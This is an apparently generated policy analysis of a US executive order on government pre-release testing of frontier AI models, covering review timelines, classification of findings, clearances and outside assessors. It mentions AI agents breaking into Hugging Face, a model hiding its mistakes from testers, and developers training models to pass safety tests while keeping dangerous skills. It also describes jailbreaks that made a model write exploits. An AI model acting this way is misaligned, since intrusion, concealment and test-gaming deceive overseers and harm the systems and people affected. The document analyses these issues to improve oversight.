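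Suppose a developer wants to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 15 March. As the press reads the order, government access could begin on 13 February, 30 days before the public launch. Under the order itself, it could begin on 30 January, 44 days before the launch. The gap grows with the length of the partner stage, which the order does not limit. A developer that gave its partners three months would have to finish the model about four months before the public could use it.

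If the developer plans no partner stage, the order provides no date to count from. The public release date is the natural substitute, but the access agreement should specify this.

The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum period for access. The order does not guarantee that testers will finish in that time, or specify whether a new period begins if the developer retrains the model to fix a problem they found. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A cautious developer would allow more time, because the wait for a designation has no fixed limit and the partner stage comes afterwards.

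### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days. Technology companies wanted 14 days, and the compromise was 30, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event because he did not like the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

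Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gives much of the credit to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who had already left the White House. A source told Axios that Sacks secured the 30-day window and kept the review voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. He also got the order limited to advanced models. Trump signed the new version on 2 June without a ceremony.

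Reports differ on whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory. The Next Web called it mandatory and said the draft would have given the government formal authority to evaluate models. Fortune described the May draft as a voluntary collaboration, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) also described a voluntary review, shortened from 90 days to 30. These outlets may have been describing different drafts, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made vetting compulsory. If the May draft was already voluntary, the companies gained only 60 days, whereas escaping a legal duty would have been a much larger gain.

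Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic each called it an important step. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the shorter review may not give agencies enough time to identify the risks, and that the voluntary design leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

### Agreeing the terms of access

Before handing anything over, the developer needs a signed agreement on terms with the agencies that will hold or use the model. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but it does not say who decides what is appropriate. Section 5 says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company could not sue under the order if an official leaked its model's design.

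According to Axios, the framework would place models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from various parts of the administration would review them. The logs would help a developer trace a leak, but the developer may have to deal with several agencies at once. A month after the meeting, industry sources told Axios that they still did not know who would review the models or how to begin.

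Under another term reported by Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Axios did not specify whose employees, but Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, AI companies could lose their best tool for up to a month, since they use unreleased models internally, often to write code. There is a safety argument for such a limit, because an unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It would help a developer to find out whose employees the limit covers before it agrees to a start date.

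The developer must also choose which version to submit. A nearly finished model gives testers the best idea of what users will receive, but if they find a serious flaw ten days before launch, the developer has little time to fix it. An earlier version leaves more time, but later training may make the results out of date. The developer must choose without knowing how close the model is to the threshold, or whether it will ever see the model's score.

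### Choosing the trusted partners

Under the order, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select the trusted partners. The aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company could find flaws in its own systems before attackers can use the same model. The order does not define a trusted partner or say who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

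Developers had previously decided for themselves who received early access. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was extending early access to another 150 organisations in 15 countries, Semafor reported. According to Axios, the framework leaves it unclear whether foreign governments qualify as trusted partners. A developer with customers abroad therefore cannot promise them early access until it has spoken to the US government.

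Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, has criticised the government's role in the selection, as Tom's Hardware reported. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how an administration could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but with no published criteria or public list, outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

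The order does not stop a developer from giving a model to partners of its own choosing, but the one well-documented case suggests that companies will be reluctant to do so. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group in June, it said it had told the government who was taking part.

### The September accord

In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a separate set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with staff who have enough power to stop the models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside audits and an independent board committee to review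 progress.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was "a start".

The accord became more concrete on 3 December, when company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed to set deadlines for its four main goals. The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). They also accepted deadlines for setting up internal controls. The accord is still nonbinding, but a company that misses a deadline will now find it harder to claim progress.

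The accord covers how companies supervise themselves and does not replace the pre-release review. The two could reach conflicting conclusions about the same model. If the NSA found a serious weakness and classified the finding, the developer's cleared staff could not describe it to an uncleared auditor. The board committee might then receive a reassuring audit that missed the weakness. Developers should ask for an unclassified summary to give their auditors and look for auditors who hold clearances.

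### Whether the review amounts to licensing

The administration says developers are free to refuse. Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Fortune reported that the White House described the order as a way for companies "to voluntarily share cutting-edge cyber models" so that the country could protect critical infrastructure. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), likewise presents the order as a measure to strengthen cyber defence and keep America's lead in AI. The order contains no penalty for declining, and the largest developers welcomed it.

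In a piece also written by Conner, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only. The argument is based on what happened after Trump signed the order. The export controls on Anthropic's two models came ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together they did, because the government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it.

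Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, shares this complaint with progressives. He told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, and he expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

The export controls may not legally contradict the order, although Conner calls them a stark contradiction of it. The clause that denies any licensing requirement covers only "this section", and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore act against a model without breaching the order, if export law allowed it. This is more worrying for developers than a contradiction would be, because the clause would then protect them from very little.

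The June events are also imperfect evidence about the framework, which officials had not yet finished. The action against Anthropic came after Fable 5 went on sale. It apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) rather than a formal test, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Conner himself allows that the government's action on Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, any developer deciding whether to join the review will remember what happened to Anthropic.

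Developers have other reasons to keep the government happy. The Congressional Research Service notes that three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A company may so be selling a model to the same departments that are testing it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that Chinese developers do not care about that.

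The review is voluntary in law, but in practice some companies are freer to refuse than others. A large American developer that sells closed models to federal agencies would take a serious risk by refusing. A small company with no federal contracts has more freedom, although it may not know whether the government wants to see its model. A developer of open models appears to be outside the framework.

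"Licensing in effect" is a fair description for the first group, except that a proper licensing law would normally tell applicants what standard they had to meet and how to appeal. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that a voluntary framework needs published criteria even more, so that companies can decide whether to take part. It asks the government to publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a fixable bug must be to become a national security emergency, what notice a company will get and how it can appeal. The companies most exposed to government pressure currently have none of this in a form they can show to a customer or a court.

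The administration's claim would be easiest to believe if a developer declined the review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences. Even then, outsiders could not be sure that the example supported the claim, because they would not know whether the model had crossed the secret threshold.

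## Choosing what to keep secret and what to tell the developer

Executive Order 14409 leaves officials to decide how much of an assessment to share with the developer, and the law lets them classify much of what their own testers write. An official who treats an evaluation as a single document will probably classify all of it, since some of it is bound to be sensitive. It is better to consider each part separately and weigh what secrecy would protect against the harm it would do.

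| Part | What secrecy protects | What secrecy costs | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The test itself, and any intelligence or weapons knowledge in the questions | Outsiders cannot spot a bad question | Secret |
| Method, such as the number of attempts and the tools allowed | Sometimes, how an agency attacks networks | Outsiders cannot tell a weak test from a strong one | Open, except for the agency's own techniques |
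| Threshold | The government's ability to stop developers from aiming just below it | Developers cannot predict whether they face a review | Secret figure, public rough equivalent |
| Score | Knowledge of which models are worth stealing | The developer cannot tell a near miss from a bad failure | Tell the developer at least roughly |
| Description of the dangerous behaviour | Instructions an attacker could follow | Engineers cannot reproduce the fault | General category for engineers, details for cleared staff |
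| Suggested fix | Usually little, though a fix can hint at the flaw | The developer has to guess | Tell the developer |

A company that cannot run the secret test would have almost no use for its exact threshold. The proposed public screen, based on computing power or capability, would serve as a rough equivalent.

### The case for secrecy

A developer that knows the test questions could train its model to pass the review without making it less dangerous. A high score in a government review counts against the model, so the developer might be tempted to teach it to refuse those particular questions while leaving the underlying skill intact. This could also happen without any dishonesty if the questions ended up in the data the company uses to train refusals. Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite problem, since a model can score too well by memorizing the answers.

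In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions the models have never seen. Scale developed a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The test has 600 questions, and Scale withholds the data from developers.

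But Scale did announce how about 30 leading models performed. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. A developer can start work on that problem without seeing the questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported a similar approach in July, in which NIST provides exclusive data to grade models.

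The risk that developers will train models on test questions is a good reason to withhold the questions but a weak reason to classify them. Testers still expose withheld questions to a developer when they send them through its interface. A contract that forbids the developer from training on the questions helps, as does writing new ones for each round of testing.

Test results could also help attackers. Until the developer fixes the weakness, attackers could use an account of how testers got past a model's safeguards to do the same. A foreign intelligence service could use a ranking of models by hacking skill to decide whose weights to steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials similarly feared that China might steal AI companies' research on encryption and use it to make its own progress.

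Even in that case, the government could publish the remedy without revealing the finding. The NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, then issued specific guidelines for businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said their discoveries did not affect the newer encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. A bank can switch to those standards without understanding the mathematics that made the switch urgent.

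Finally, test questions can reveal secrets. A well-chosen question about building a nuclear weapon shows which step is difficult, and the marking scheme contains the answer. A cyber test based on a software flaw that the NSA has found but not disclosed would reveal the flaw to anyone who read the test. Preventing such disclosures is the best argument for classification, because other measures can't do it. A contract can stop a developer from training on test questions, and a short delay can keep a jailbreak secret until engineers have fixed it, but neither makes it safe to share nuclear weapon design information with an uncleared company.

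### The case against secrecy

Secret tests can have the same faults as other tests, but fewer people can notice them. The marking scheme may contain a wrong answer, or the testers may give the model too few attempts. A test can also go out of date. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that leading models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks that measure hacking skill. Once every strong model passes a test, it no longer distinguishes the dangerous models from the rest. Researchers would soon point out this problem in a public benchmark, but only officials would know about it in a classified one.

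The administration has been reluctant to allow outside scrutiny. The Information reported that the administration refused to give Protect Democracy key framework documents despite an agreement the two had reached in September.

Developers also cannot tell whether the government treats them and their rivals alike. If officials hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through, the reason may be the models' scores or one company's better political connections in Washington, and neither company can find out which. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right backed the September letter asking for the framework's release. Publishing the framework would help smaller companies prepare, but it would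 not show them how a rival scored. Someone with access to both companies' files would have to compare them to check whether they were treated alike.

The most practical objection is that engineers cannot fix a fault they are not allowed to know about. The best-documented example is the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic, which put the company in much the same position as a classified review would have, although it was not one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

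According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company and the government reviewed the underlying report together. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

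This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But anyone with access to the other models can easily repeat its comparison, which bears directly on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Officials either had not made this comparison before they acted or had not told Anthropic about it. A developer cannot point out that rival products already do the same thing if it never sees the finding.

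Together, these arguments favour keeping the questions secret and telling the developer much more of the rest than it can now rely on getting. The reasons for secrecy apply mostly to the questions and detailed descriptions of attacks, while the drawbacks come mostly from hiding the method, the score and the fault.

### Ways of passing on a finding

An agency can give some of the developer's staff security clearances and brief them in full. This conveys the most information, but it helps only if the cleared staff include someone who builds the safeguards. A fix that reveals the secret finding may itself be classified, so the agency should decide in advance what a cleared engineer may write down outside the secure room.

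In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, Khan (2026) warns that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist "in usable form". She thinks classification and sharing may pose much bigger problems than gathering the intelligence.

An unclassified summary reaches the engineers directly, but a nervous official can remove so much that it becomes useless. For example, "The model raises cybersecurity concerns" is unclassified but true of every leading model. Khan discusses the opposite problem, in which companies remove too much from their public safety reports, and recommends a fixed list of contents, a full version on file with a regulator, and somebody to rule on disputed removals. The same measures would work for government summaries. With a fixed list, an official who left out the category of dangerous behaviour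 would leave a visible blank, which the developer could question.

Telling a developer only whether its model passed or failed reveals the least. That is enough for a developer whose model passes, but almost useless to one whose model fails, because the developer does not know whether to retrain the model or adjust a filter. Repeated tests can also reveal a little about the passing threshold. A developer that submitted versions of varying strength could halve the range of possible thresholds with each result, and so locate the threshold on a 100-point scale after about seven results. This is hardly a danger when each model gets one review, but an agency that offers quick retests should probably limit their number.

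Another option is to find the same weakness again without using classified information. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. If the NSA found a weakness using classified questions, CAISI could look for it using unclassified ones and give the developer a full account. An official would still need to confirm that this account did not reveal the classified findings. This approach would not work for a weakness that testers can find only by using secret knowledge.

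The agency can also turn its secret knowledge into a tool that people without clearances can use, as the NNSA did with Anthropic.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

The classifier is meant to tell a scientist asking Claude about reactors from a spy probing it for weapons secrets, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) put it. Once Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams had built it from the NNSA's shareable list of warning signs, the two sides had to find out whether it worked. Anthropic describes how they did so:

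1. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set of invented ones, some worrying and some harmless.
2. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each label was right.
3. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The NNSA could not share its classified findings, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. The invented prompts avoided both problems because they contained no user data and the NNSA could mark them right or wrong without explaining the physics.

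FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of weapons queries, raised no false alarms and had an overall accuracy of 96.2%. If all the errors were missed weapons queries, a 5.2% miss rate and a 3.8% overall error rate would mean that about 73% of the prompts concerned weapons. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% or 4% of harmless conversations could still flag none of those 80.

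This matters because real conversations about nuclear weapons development are rare. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic had false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was on.

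The NNSA kept the weapons knowledge behind the list secret. Anthropic did not include the list in its announcement, but it promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build something similar with the NNSA. A user who could see which questions the classifier flagged might infer what was on the list. Anthropic seems to have limited this risk by using the classifier for monitoring, so users see no refusals that would reveal which questions were flagged.

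This is the best example so far of how to pass on a secret finding. It works because people can often recognise a dangerous question from signs that do not reveal the answer. However, the tool does not remove any knowledge from the model.

It will probably also be harder to repeat in cybersecurity, the subject of the 2026 reviews. When Anthropic set out which cyber tasks Fable 5 should block, it noted that developing exploits and breaking into systems are part of a security professional's ordinary work. Whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and with whose permission. A list of warning signs from the NSA would be less useful there, because an attacker and a defender may type the same words.

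### Outside assessors with clearances

None of these methods helps if the test itself is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside party with the right technical knowledge can catch errors. The officials the director must consult cannot overrule the decision and may not have the staff to check the NSA's technical work.

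The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which contractors run with federal money. It names four possible sources:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

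These centres already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services.

The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. That may be optimistic for a 30-day review, since an extra week would take up nearly a quarter of it. Assessors would need much less time and fewer resources if they checked the test rather than every result. They could examine the questions, marking and threshold twice a year, when no developer was waiting, and look at a model only when its score was close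 to the threshold or the developer disputed it.

A harder problem is whether the centres would be independent of the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that such centres depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them. The government presumes that this relationship helps them give objective advice. But the Federation recommends the four centres partly because they already work with the agencies that run the benchmark, and the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. The centres should be good at catching technical mistakes, but they may be slower to say that the NSA has set the threshold in the wrong place.

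A centre with a different sponsor could avoid this. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department that would, among other things, measure and evaluate AI models. It would be further from the NSA, but it would first have to be set up. Another option is private assessors, which OpenAI's proposals assume. Khan points out that this industry would have to start from scratch and that, with only about five leading developers to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent.

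The existing defence centres are therefore the best choice for the next year or two, provided that they also report to someone outside the NSA. The National Cyber Director, whom the NSA's director must already consult, would be an obvious candidate. Assessors who could see every company's file could also compare how the government had treated rival models, which the companies cannot do themselves.

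### One failed cyber test, written up twice

Suppose a developer submits a model with safeguards that are supposed to stop it from writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The NSA's testers find that it sometimes writes them anyway. Their internal finding might look like this invented example, where (S) marks Secret paragraphs and (U) marks unclassified ones.

> (U) The testers used the version submitted on 4 May, with all safeguards on.
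>
> (S) The model completed 9 of the 30 tasks in Set K, above the threshold of 5.
>
> (S) Set K imitates equipment that a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into. Annex 1 explains how the agency knows this.
>
> (S) Annex 2 contains the prompts, the model's answers and the wording that got past the safeguards.
>
> (U) The testers found the failures in the agent product and none in the chat product.

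An engineer without a clearance could not do much with the two unclassified paragraphs, which do not even say what the model did wrong. The testers therefore write a separate summary:

> With its safeguards on, the model sometimes wrote working exploits, which the developer's policy forbids. It did so repeatedly in the agent product, on several kinds of task, but not in chat. The testers needed no unusual skill at prompting. Other widely available models failed the same tasks. The testers rate the problem as high severity and recommend making the safeguards as strict about exploit writing in the agent product as they are in chat. They will repeat the test on a corrected version and report whether it passes.

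The summary leaves out the score, the threshold, the equipment, the foreign service and the prompts. The engineer can still learn from it which product to look at, which behaviour to stop and how serious the problem is. The engineer can then write new exploit tasks, run them in both products and look for the difference between the results. If the safeguards fail on the new tasks too, the developer has reproduced the fault without seeing any secret information. It can then correct the safeguards, check that they still allow ordinary coding and send the model back for review.

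The severity rating is useful only if the testers and the developer mean the same thing by "high". Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks after the dispute in June, with five levels from informational to critical. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Testers can usually describe all four factors in general terms. On the draft scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for ease of discovery. This is reasonable while the technique stays secret, but the testers should tell the developer that the score depends on secrecy, in case the technique leaks.

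The sentence about other models deserves the most care because the rating depends on it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer that doubts the testers' comparison can try its own exploit tasks on rival models and send back the results, as Anthropic did in June.

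If the engineer cannot reproduce the fault, a cleared colleague can read the annexes and, with the agency's permission, say whether the engineer is looking in the right place. If that doesn't work, the developer should ask the testers for one more specific fact, such as the programming language or the length of the sessions. Officials will approve that more easily than a general request for more detail.

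The summary is unclassified, but the developer should not circulate it widely before the retest. Even a general statement that the agent product is weaker than chat would help an attacker decide where to start.

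## Finding where classification adds time

A classified review of an AI model has about eight steps:

1. Clear the developer's staff.
2. Approve the rooms and computers that will hold classified material.
3. Put the model on a classified network, or reach it from one.
4. Test the model.
5. Check the report for classified information and mark it.
6. Get the agencies to agree on the findings.
7. Prepare an unclassified summary.
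8. Test the model again after the developer has fixed it.

An unclassified review would still include the tests, the agreement among agencies and the retest. The other steps exist only because something is secret. Secrecy can also add retests, since an engineer who has not seen the full finding may fix the wrong thing.

A short step can delay a release more than a long one if it can't start until testing is under way. A clearance can take eight months, but a company can start the process long before it has a model to test. Writing a summary of the testers' findings may take only a week, but that week comes out of the 30 days the order allows for government access, because nobody can write the summary until the testers have found something.

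### People and premises

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations and also vets companies that need access to classified information. These are the latest figures for the approvals a developer may need:

| Approval | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret clearance, industry | 243 days | Average of all cases |
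| Secret clearance, industry | 197 days | Average of all cases |
| Top Secret clearance, whole government | 205 days | Average of the fastest 90% |
| Secret clearance, whole government | 92 days | Average of the fastest 90% |
| Transfer of an existing clearance | Up to 2 days | Moves within the Defense Department |
| Facility clearance for a company | None published | The target is 14 days for 90% of cases |
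| Accreditation of a secure facility | 12 to 18 months | An industry representative's estimate |
| Authorisation of a classified computer system | 64 days | DCSA's average, against a limit of 90 |

DCSA gave the industry figures to an advisory committee, and ClearanceJobs reported them in September 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) gives older figures for the whole government and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The difference between 205 and 243 days therefore doesn't show that the wait grew by 38 days. A developer should plan on the higher figure, because its engineers may not be among the quick cases.

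More than half of the 243 days goes on adjudication, in which an official reads the finished investigation and decides whether to grant the clearance. About 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were waiting at this stage in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). An official told the same meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Most applicants therefore face delay rather than refusal, but refusals could be more common at an AI company if its staff have more foreign ties than the usual defence contractor's.

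All these numbers may be inaccurate. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the Council reported a Secret figure of 104 days for one quarter, then three months later gave 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the change. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that many of the statistics used to oversee clearances were inaccurate or incomplete, partly because DCSA had made a calculation error.

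The quickest way to get a cleared engineer is to hire someone who already has a clearance. Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* (2026) gives a figure of two days for transfers, but it covers only moves within the Defense Department. Agencies can also let people start work on the basis of a preliminary decision. But the Council's targets for 2028 are 45 days for most high-risk positions and 25 for moderate-risk ones, so even a decision made on time could use up most of a 30-day review.

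The company also needs its own clearance, and Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA says it is "unable to provide a timeline" for one. Once DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, the company has 20 days to send its governance documents and 45 to send its managers' investigation requests and fingerprints. A company that took all 45 days would still be preparing its paperwork when a 30-day review ended. DCSA returns 67% of packages because something is missing, often a chart showing who ultimately owns the company.

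AI developers may find this paperwork harder than most companies do. An investor with a veto on the board can count as one of the "key management personnel", and DCSA decides which of them need clearances. The government's form on foreign influence also has a question about agreements with foreign persons, and a developer that sells its models around the world has many such agreements. An industry representative complained at the March meeting that the question was so broad that companies needed months of internal work to answer it.

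DCSA (2026) aims to vet 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their packages and the rest within 30. Meeting that target would be a large improvement, but it is little guide to how long a company applying today will wait. The target also excludes the time a company spends finding a sponsor and preparing the package.

Rooms for classified material need separate approval. An industry representative gave the estimate of 12 to 18 months for accrediting a facility, but he had just been discussing the standard for intelligence-grade rooms and may have meant those. Two recent changes could help with less sensitive work. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas by following DCSA's procedures. A pilot scheme also lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's approved systems instead of building their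 own, though it is unclear whether such a provider has enough computing power to run a leading AI model.

### Connecting the model to a classified network

If the government runs the model itself, technicians must copy the weights onto a classified network, check the files for malicious code and find enough suitable chips. They must then get the model working without the internet services it normally relies on. If the model stays with the developer, the connection and the developer's computers need authorisation. Authorising a system takes 64 days on average, more than twice the length of the review.

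NIST (2026) announced in May that CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. No agency has published how long it takes to move a model into one. A developer can arrange to rehearse the move with a model it has already released, because most problems will come from the network and surrounding software, which change less between versions than the weights do.

After a fix, the technicians may have to repeat the same work. If the developer retrains the model, they must copy and check the new weights before the retest, but if it only adjusts a filter, they may need to replace just one small program. A developer choosing between two equally good fixes should therefore ask which one the testers can load faster.

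### From the test to the fix

Marking the report is quick when a classification guide already covers the findings. A finding that the guide doesn't cover, such as that a model hides its mistakes from testers, may have to wait for a decision from an original classification authority. Officials could reduce this delay by writing the guide to cover broad kinds of behaviour as well as scores, and by naming someone who can rule on unexpected findings the same day.

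Agencies would need time to agree even without secrecy. Classification adds to that time because each agency must also decide what it will allow to leave the secure room. If a test uses the NSA's knowledge of a foreign hacking group and the Energy Department's knowledge of power stations, both agencies will want to read the summary. Even if their officials agree that the model is dangerous, they may spend a week arguing over one sentence in that summary.

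The developer can start work before everything is settled. Cleared engineers can hear the finding as soon as the testers are confident of it, while the full report is still circulating among the agencies. Everyone else gets their first useful information from the unclassified summary, so any delay in approving it also delays the fix.

### A 30-day review, worked twice

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on Wednesday 31 March 2027. Government access begins on Monday 1 March, and the 30 days end on 30 March. The testers find that the model's safeguards sometimes fail to stop it from writing exploits, and the developer agrees to fix the problem before the partners get the model.

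In one version, the developer has engineers with security clearances and an approved facility that the testers have already used with an earlier model, and it has agreed with the agencies on what a summary will contain. In the other, the developer has prepared nothing and lends the government a copy of the weights because it has nowhere to host a classified test.

The table shows the critical path, the chain of steps in which each can start only after the one before it is finished. All durations are assumptions, given in calendar days.

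| Step | With preparation | Without preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Get the model running on a classified network | 2 days, to 2 March | 7 days, to 7 March |
| Test it | 10 days, to 12 March | 10 days, to 17 March |
| Mark the full report | Not on the critical path | 5 days, to 22 March |
| Agree on what may leave the secure room | Settled beforehand | 3 days, to 25 March |
| Tell the developer what is wrong | 2 days, to 14 March | 5 days, to 30 March |
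| Fix the fault | 6 days, to 20 March | 9 days, to 8 April |
| Retest the model | 3 days, to 23 March | 3 days, to 11 April |
| Agree on the final result | 3 days, to 26 March | 3 days, to 14 April |

The prepared developer finishes on 26 March, four days before the government's access period ends. Officials still have to mark the full report, but they do it while the engineers work on the fix. The unprepared developer finishes on 14 April, 15 days after the access period ends. Its engineers learn what is wrong on 30 March, when the government has no time left.

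An unclassified review of the same model would finish on 24 March, assuming it needs one day to connect the testers, one day to pass on their findings, and the same time as the prepared version for the other steps. On these assumptions, classification adds two days for the prepared developer and 21 for the unprepared one.

Clearances account for little of that difference. If the unprepared developer had still cleared nobody, but had rehearsed the transfer to the government's network and agreed on the contents of the summary, getting the model running would have taken two days and telling the developer what was wrong another two. Even with nine days for the fix, the review would have ended on 29 March, just inside the limit. That date depends on the summary giving the developer enough information to make the fix, which is more likely for a fault in a filter than for one that involves secret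 knowledge.

The delay would be much longer if the developer refused to lend its weights and wanted to host the classified test itself. If it began every application on 1 March 2027 and each took the average time, it would get its Secret clearances on 13 September and its Top Secret clearances on 29 October. By the industry estimate, an intelligence-grade facility would be ready between the end of February and the end of August 2028. Authorising the computers might take another two months, and by then customers would have moved on to newer models.

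Some delays would have little to do with classification. If the tests took 14 days, the prepared developer would have no time to spare. If its first fix failed, another fix and retest would take nine more days and push the finish to 4 April.

### Preparing before there is a model

Skadden advises developers to consider which staff, processes and security clearances they will need for classified evaluations. Since a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, a company should choose people who are likely to be working on safeguards in a year, whatever model they work on now. It should get clearances for more than one person, in case somebody leaves or is ill during the review.

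Developers and agencies can do most of the slow work together before a review starts:

- Find a sponsor and apply for the facility clearance, with an ownership chart that traces every large shareholding to a named owner.
- Decide where the classified test will run, and authorise that system.
- Rehearse the test with an older model, including the transfer of a corrected version.
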